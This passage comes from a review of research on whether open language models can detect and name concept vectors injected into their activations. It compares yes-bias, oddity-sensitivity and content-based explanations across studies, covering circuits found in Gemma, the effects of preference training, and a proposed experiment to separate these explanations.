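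| Bias towards "yes" | Makes "yes" more likely, whatever the question | More "yes" answers to unrelated questions |
| Sensitivity to anything unusual | Makes the model's state irregular, as a strange prompt can | Reports of an injection when only the prompt is strange |
| Detection without content | Produces a signal that something inside has changed | Detection without knowledge of the concept, and default guesses when asked to name it |
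| Detection with content | Makes the model register which concept is present | More "yes" answers when the question names the right concept |

More than one of these could be true of the same model. Nearly all the tests use open models, because outside researchers cannot alter the activations of the Claude models in which Lindsey first found the effect.

### Whether injection just produces "yes"

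Lindsey saw no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, but the post *Introspection or entropy?* objects that counting answers is too crude. Let g be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If these are the only two answers,

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

Suppose an injection adds 5 to g, the log-odds of a "yes", for every question. If g starts at −15 for "Is the Earth flat?", the chance of a "yes" rises from 0.00003 percent to 0.005 percent, which is too small a change to notice in a sample of answers. If g starts at −2 for "Do you detect an injected thought?", the chance rises from 12 to 95 percent. The model would seem to detect injections, although the injection raised g by the same amount for both questions.

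The post therefore measured g directly in 14 open models, using 50 concepts. On average, injection raised g no more for the detection question than for factual questions, but the models differed widely. Injection shifted Qwen 1.7B 4.1 points further towards "yes" on the detection question than on the factual ones, and Qwen 32B 2.8 points less far. The near-zero average difference therefore does not show that every model lacks the effect.

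A second, more consistent pattern was that injection moved g towards zero. Confident "no" answers became less confident, and so did confident "yes" answers, such as the answer to "Is the Earth round?". On this account, steering mainly makes a model less sure of whatever it would have said. The post also reversed the detection question, asking "Was this a control trial (no injection)?", so that a model that detected the injection should move towards "no". Qwen 235B did move towards "no", but it moved the same way on plain facts. Qwen 14B moved towards "yes", so injecting a concept made it more likely to deny the injection.

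Lost confidence can explain only part of the evidence. When g shrinks to zero, "yes" and "no" become equally likely, so this effect alone cannot push "yes" above 50 percent. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B. The model detected some of them far more than half the time, including "trees" at 97 percent, and gave no false alarms on control trials. It also kept detecting injections when the prompt offered a reward for detection but a penalty for mentioning any concept, so it was not saying "yes" just to get a chance to talk about the concept.

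Macar and colleagues also describe two results by Godet on Mistral 22B. In the first, injection made the model more likely to answer "yes" to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" by about as much as it did for the detection question, which a bias towards "yes" could explain. Such a bias could not explain the second result, in which the model still did better than chance on a detection task that didn't use "yes" or "no" answers.

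### Repeating the experiment with 821 concepts

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 nouns on two of the largest open models. They varied the injection layer and strength and counted only coherent answers. The table gives rates averaged over injection strengths.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at the best layer (%) | 53.9 (layer 30) | 31.7 (layer 30) |
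| Detection at the worst layer (%) | 3.6 (layer 80) | 4.3 (layer 70) |
| Correct naming at the best layer (%) | 13.9 (layer 70) | 12.9 (layer 30) |
| Correct naming at the worst layer (%) | 1.3 (layer 80) | 0.7 (layer 80) |
| False alarms on control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

There were few control trials, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10 percent where there were no false alarms in 30 trials, and about 6 percent where there were none in 50. The detection rate at the best layers is still far above both limits.

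Lederman and Mahowald then tried control questions that were much closer to the real one. They kept the story about injected thoughts but asked Qwen questions whose correct answer was "no": whether it now felt as though it had hands, whether another model had received an injection, or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. At those layers, injection seems to make Qwen more likely to say "yes" to this kind of question, regardless of whom it is about.

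At other layers, the question about Qwen itself got more "yes" answers than any control, but the controls were still well above zero. At layer 30 and the highest strength, steering made Qwen claim to feel that it had hands 29 percent of the time and agree about the cow 16 percent of the time. A good part of the detection rate may therefore be a bias toward "yes", and only the excess over the controls is evidence of detection. Two of the later experiments used only settings where Qwen rarely said "yes" about the other model. This makes sense for studying detection, but those settings are not typical.

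They also used the logit lens on trials in which the models answered "no". This method treats a middle layer's activation as if it were the final layer's and converts it directly into word probabilities. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection. On unrelated questions with the answer "no", injection lowered the ratio. This comparison avoids the problem with counting answers and is good evidence against a general bias towards "yes" in these two models. The result also conflicts with what *Introspection or entropy?* found for factual questions, perhaps because that post measured the final output, while the logit lens was applied to earlier layers.

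### Apples

When the models detected an injection but named the wrong concept, their guesses were largely unrelated to the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a standard example of a word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97 percent when asked to "Name a word". This does not explain Llama's guesses, because Llama gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01 percent and gives "cloud" a higher one. Even with "apple" excluded, both models' wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

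Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic". The model registers that something is unusual, then makes up a likely answer about what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain their choices by guessing. Three further experiments support the idea that detection and naming are separate:

- **A hint:** the researchers had the model reply "Bread." instead of "Ok." before the question, in trials where they injected "bread". In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.
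- **Early stopping:** they stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt, before it began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later.
- **Timing:** wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answer. Correct names appeared after about 15 words with an injection at layer 20, and after about 43 with one at layer 35. In many trials, the answer showed from its first word whether the model claimed to detect anything.

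The early stopping result suggests that, at later layers, the model often names the concept correctly because the vector keeps pushing it towards that word while it writes. *Introspection or entropy?* calls this "concept leakage". At layers 20 to 40, however, stopping the injection early made no significant difference, so the continuing push cannot explain the correct names there.

The wrong guesses are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show what a model does when it fails to identify a concept. It might still recognise the concept on the trials where it succeeds. The hint does not settle whether it does. A person who notices a faint smell may be unable to name it until someone says "cinnamon", but the smell still helps them recognise that the word is right.

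A better test of whether detection involves content is to ask the model about a specific concept rather than have it name one. *Introspection or entropy?* asked models whether they detected a thought about, for example, "oceans" after injecting either "oceans" or a very different concept such as "masquerades". A model that registers the content should say "yes" more often when the two match. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference. The test covered seven depths, from early layers to the last, and averaging over them could obscure an effect confined to one depth. Still, this is the most direct evidence that detection in open models does not depend on the concept.

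### When only the prompt is strange

In the usual experiment, every trial is either normal or injected, so "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. No detection rate can show which of the two the model responds to. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial in which they injected nothing. Instead, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

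The models first had only two options to choose from, an injected thought or nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B gave few false alarms on normal trials and detected a fair share of real injections, but they also often classified the obsession prompt as an injection. This could be a reasonable answer, since neither option mentioned the prompt and someone who had just read "you are obsessed with oceans" might well call that an injected thought.

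The researchers then added a third option, that the text had manipulated the model. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injection option. Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed, though it had largely reproduced the original result with two options. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity. They do not claim that the models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to distinguish injection from manipulation by the text.

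The result for Qwen3 32B reveals little about how it distinguishes the two interventions, because it mostly stopped reporting either when given three options. Llama's result is more informative. But a model could detect a change in its own state without identifying the cause, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A person can feel dizzy without knowing whether the cause is illness or the movement of a boat.

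However, models do not treat every oddity as an injection. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment with the hint, the model's own turn contained a word that made no sense in the conversation, but without an injection, neither model ever reported one. An obsession prompt may confuse models because it activates a concept much as a vector does, whereas a single stray word has a weaker effect.

### How Gemma detects an injection

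Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside Gemma 3 27B. They began with the simplest possibility, that some concept vectors happen to point along a direction that makes the model say "yes". Call the direction d. The model would then detect a vector v whenever v · d exceeded some positive threshold. For two concepts A and B,

(A − B) · d = −((B − A) · d)

so at most one of A − B and B − A could exceed the threshold. Among 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, it detected both differences in 23.3 percent. A single direction cannot produce this.

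They also split each concept vector into two parts, one along the direction that best separates the average detected concept from the average undetected one, and the remainder. They then swapped one part at a time between detected and undetected concepts.

| Vector | Detected concepts (%) | Undetected concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.1 | 8.8 |
| Part along the direction exchanged | 39.0 | 34.2 |
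| Everything else exchanged | 44.4 | 32.8 |

Both parts matter about equally. The researchers also ruled out vector length as the explanation, which makes it less likely that the model uses a simple threshold on the size of its activations.

To find the features involved, they used transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what an MLP computes from its input. They describe a process with three steps:

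1. The injected vector activates "evidence carriers" in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of these features, each responding to a different direction. Some match the concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to general things such as exclamations.
2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers. Gates are most active when there is no injection, and their activity falls as researchers steer harder in either direction.
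3. Active gates promote the answer "no". When they are suppressed, the model can report a detection.

Interventions support this account. When the researchers restored the main gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1 percent of the time. Removing the evidence carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled its activity. The features that most strongly promoted "yes" made no difference, so detection seems to come from suppressing a default "no".

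This circuit explains how a model can detect many concepts without a separate detector for each. It could also explain some results that look like bias. Many gates respond to text that comes before or within negative answers in general. If injection suppresses these gates whatever the question is, it would also make the model less sure that the Earth is not flat, which is what *Introspection or entropy?* found. Because the evidence carriers include ordinary features for things like geology, nothing in the circuit clearly represents that an injection has happened. The circuit may be closer to detecting that too many features are active for the context.

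Naming the concept depends mostly on components other than the gates. The researchers began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", so it only had to supply the concept. Restoring the gates lowered its success at naming from 57.7 to 46.2 percent, a much smaller drop than for detection. Detection was highest with injections in the middle layers, while naming kept improving towards the end of the network. One would expect this pattern if late injections simply make the model say the concept's word.

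### Where the ability comes from

Gemma without chat training reported injections about 40 percent of the time, whether or not a concept had been injected. To find out what changes this, Macar and colleagues used OLMo 3.1 32B, because its developers published versions from each stage of training. One stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good replies. The next, preference training, uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The researchers also ran their own versions of preference training on the model produced by supervised fine-tuning.

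| Version of OLMo | Detection rate minus false alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Released, after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Released, after preference training | +9.8 |
| Researchers' preference training | +14.4 |
| Same, with preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Same, with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| More supervised training on the preferred replies | −13.5 |

Comparing good replies with bad ones seems to be what helps, since imitating the same good replies did not. The subject of the replies mattered little, as training on any one type of data produced some ability and leaving out any one type did not remove it.

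It is surprising that general preference training would teach a model to detect injections. One explanation is that it mainly teaches the model to answer "no" by default. Any effect of an injection that weakens this default will then separate injected trials from normal ones. Consistent with this, false alarms fell to almost zero during preference training, and Gemma's main gate showed its characteristic pattern much more weakly before chat training. The effect in OLMo is also small. After preference training, the released model detected and named only 3.5 percent of injected concepts.

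Training models to refuse requests seems to hold such reports down.

### Detection that the output denies

A model may carry information about an injection and still answer "no". Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, studied this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. The text of that first part was fixed, so the model could not have noticed strange words in its own output. Transformers store some results of their computations on earlier tokens, and the model could learn of the injection only from these stored results.

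The researchers began the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes". With a plain prompt, it was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. They then added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9 percent with an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one. If the added text had just made the model more likely to say "yes", both probabilities would have risen substantially.

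The logit lens showed a much stronger signal inside the model. When a concept was injected, the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw similar late suppression in the larger models they tested. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not know the cause.

They also tested whether the model held information about which concept it had received. The model had to give the concept's number from a list of nine, reordered each time, so a vector that made the word "death" more likely would not directly produce the right number. They measured success in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities, so perfect identification would be 3.17 bits. With the plain prompt, the answers in the late layers carried 0.61 bits, which is like narrowing nine options to about six. With the informative document,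 they carried 1.05 bits, which is like narrowing the options to between four and five.

The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model correctly identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent, but never "cats" or "bread". Random noise of the same size as the vectors had almost no effect on detection, so not just any disturbance is enough.

This is the best evidence that something about the content is available after steering stops. But the injected concept may remain active and make its own word stand out in the list, as it would if the text had mentioned it. The model would then pick the right number without detecting the injection. Lederman and Mahowald make this point, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it. Detection was at chance with the prompt that gave the most information about content.

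Other controls also leave room for simpler explanations. Injection barely changed the answers to questions with obvious answers, but it shifted the answers to confusing questions, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, it shifted these answers more than the answer to the question about injection. When the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights, the model did at least as well as when the prompt correctly described the injection. So the model apparently could not tell what kind of change had been made.

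The effect of the prompt also varies between models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A low detection rate with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information, and a prompt that produces a high rate in one model may not do so in another.

### Training and partial reports

A little training might be enough to make a model report information it already has. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that they added to Gemma's activations on every trial, whether or not they also injected a concept. On 100 concepts outside the training set, the vector raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by about 55, with no false alarms. One constant vector cannot do much computation, so it probably makes Gemma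 more likely to report a signal that was already there.

Larger changes to a model can improve its reports further. Macar and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect up to 95.5 percent of injections and name 71.2 percent of concepts that were not in the training data. These results show that the activations contain enough information for accurate reports. They are weaker evidence about whether untrained models introspect. Singh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may build a new mechanism for the task.

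Models can also report the strength of an injection more accurately than its content. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found this in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The result fits the other evidence that detection and naming are separate, since a signal that grows with the size of a disturbance could reveal its strength without its content.

### When the vector is wrong

The concept assigned to an injected vector is itself an interpretation of the model's representations, although researchers treat it as known in all of these experiments. A vector labelled "bread" may also contain the idea of food, the form of the request used to make it, or something nobody has thought of. If the model answers "food", the grader marks it wrong, even though "food" may describe the vector better than "bread" does.

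The vectors seem to contain more than the concepts they are labeled with. In Gemma, detection rates ranged from 97 percent for "trees" to 0 for "monuments". The direction that separated detected from undetected concepts was associated with words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. Vectors for concepts closer to the "facts" end also tended to promote the concepts' own names more strongly. A concept may therefore be easy to detect because of how its vector was made, not because the model has better access to it.

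Bad vectors probably do not explain most of the wrong names. "Apple" would have to be a good description of the vectors for hundreds of unrelated concepts, which could happen only if those vectors shared some large component. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that ordinary steering with their "cat" vector made the model talk about cats, yet the model never identified the concept from the list. A more thorough check would give the altered activation to a separate decoder, such as a natural language autoencoder. If the decoder's output describes bread but the model answers "apple", the model's report is more likely to be wrong than the vector.

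### What the simpler explanations leave over

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller also examined how models' tendency to deny having mental states affects their answers, and tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. The overall results were "fairly messy". Other factors could account for much of the apparent introspection, which weakens the case for it but doesn't settle the question. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can test in this way, and Shiller thinks those developers now have to show that their models are different.

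That is a fair summary of the results on open models. A general bias towards "yes" explains some of the reports, especially at certain layers, but not detection without a yes/no answer or the rates above 50 percent. Sensitivity to unusual states explains more, and the circuit in Gemma looks like a mechanism for it. Detection without content is a more specific version of the same idea, in which the signal comes from a change inside the model and a strange prompt alone would not produce it. Detection with content has the weakest support, though it remains possible given the results with nine concepts.

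One experiment could separate these possibilities by using two concepts in the same trial, one from the prompt and one injected. Researchers would tell the model that it is obsessed with oceans and inject "bread" into the earlier part of the conversation. They would adjust the injection strength until both concepts were equally active according to a separate decoder, and stop injecting before the question. The model would then choose the concept that had not come from the text, using a shuffled, numbered list that included "none". Other trials would have only the prompt, only the injection or neither, and researchers would regularly swap which concept was prompted and which was injected.

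| Hypothesis | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Bias towards "yes" | No advantage, since no answer is "yes" |
| Sensitivity to anything unusual | "None" is equally rare after an injection and after the obsession prompt |
| Detection without content | "None" is rarer after an injection, but the model picks "oceans" as often as "bread" |
| Detection with content | The model picks "bread" |

Choosing "bread" would still not prove that the model has a second-order representation, because it might only detect that a concept is active and that the text does not mention it. Looking at the gates during the same trials would help show how the model reached its answer. If the obsession prompt suppresses the gates as much as an injection does, the gates respond to unusual states in general, and the model must be using something else to tell the prompt from the injection.
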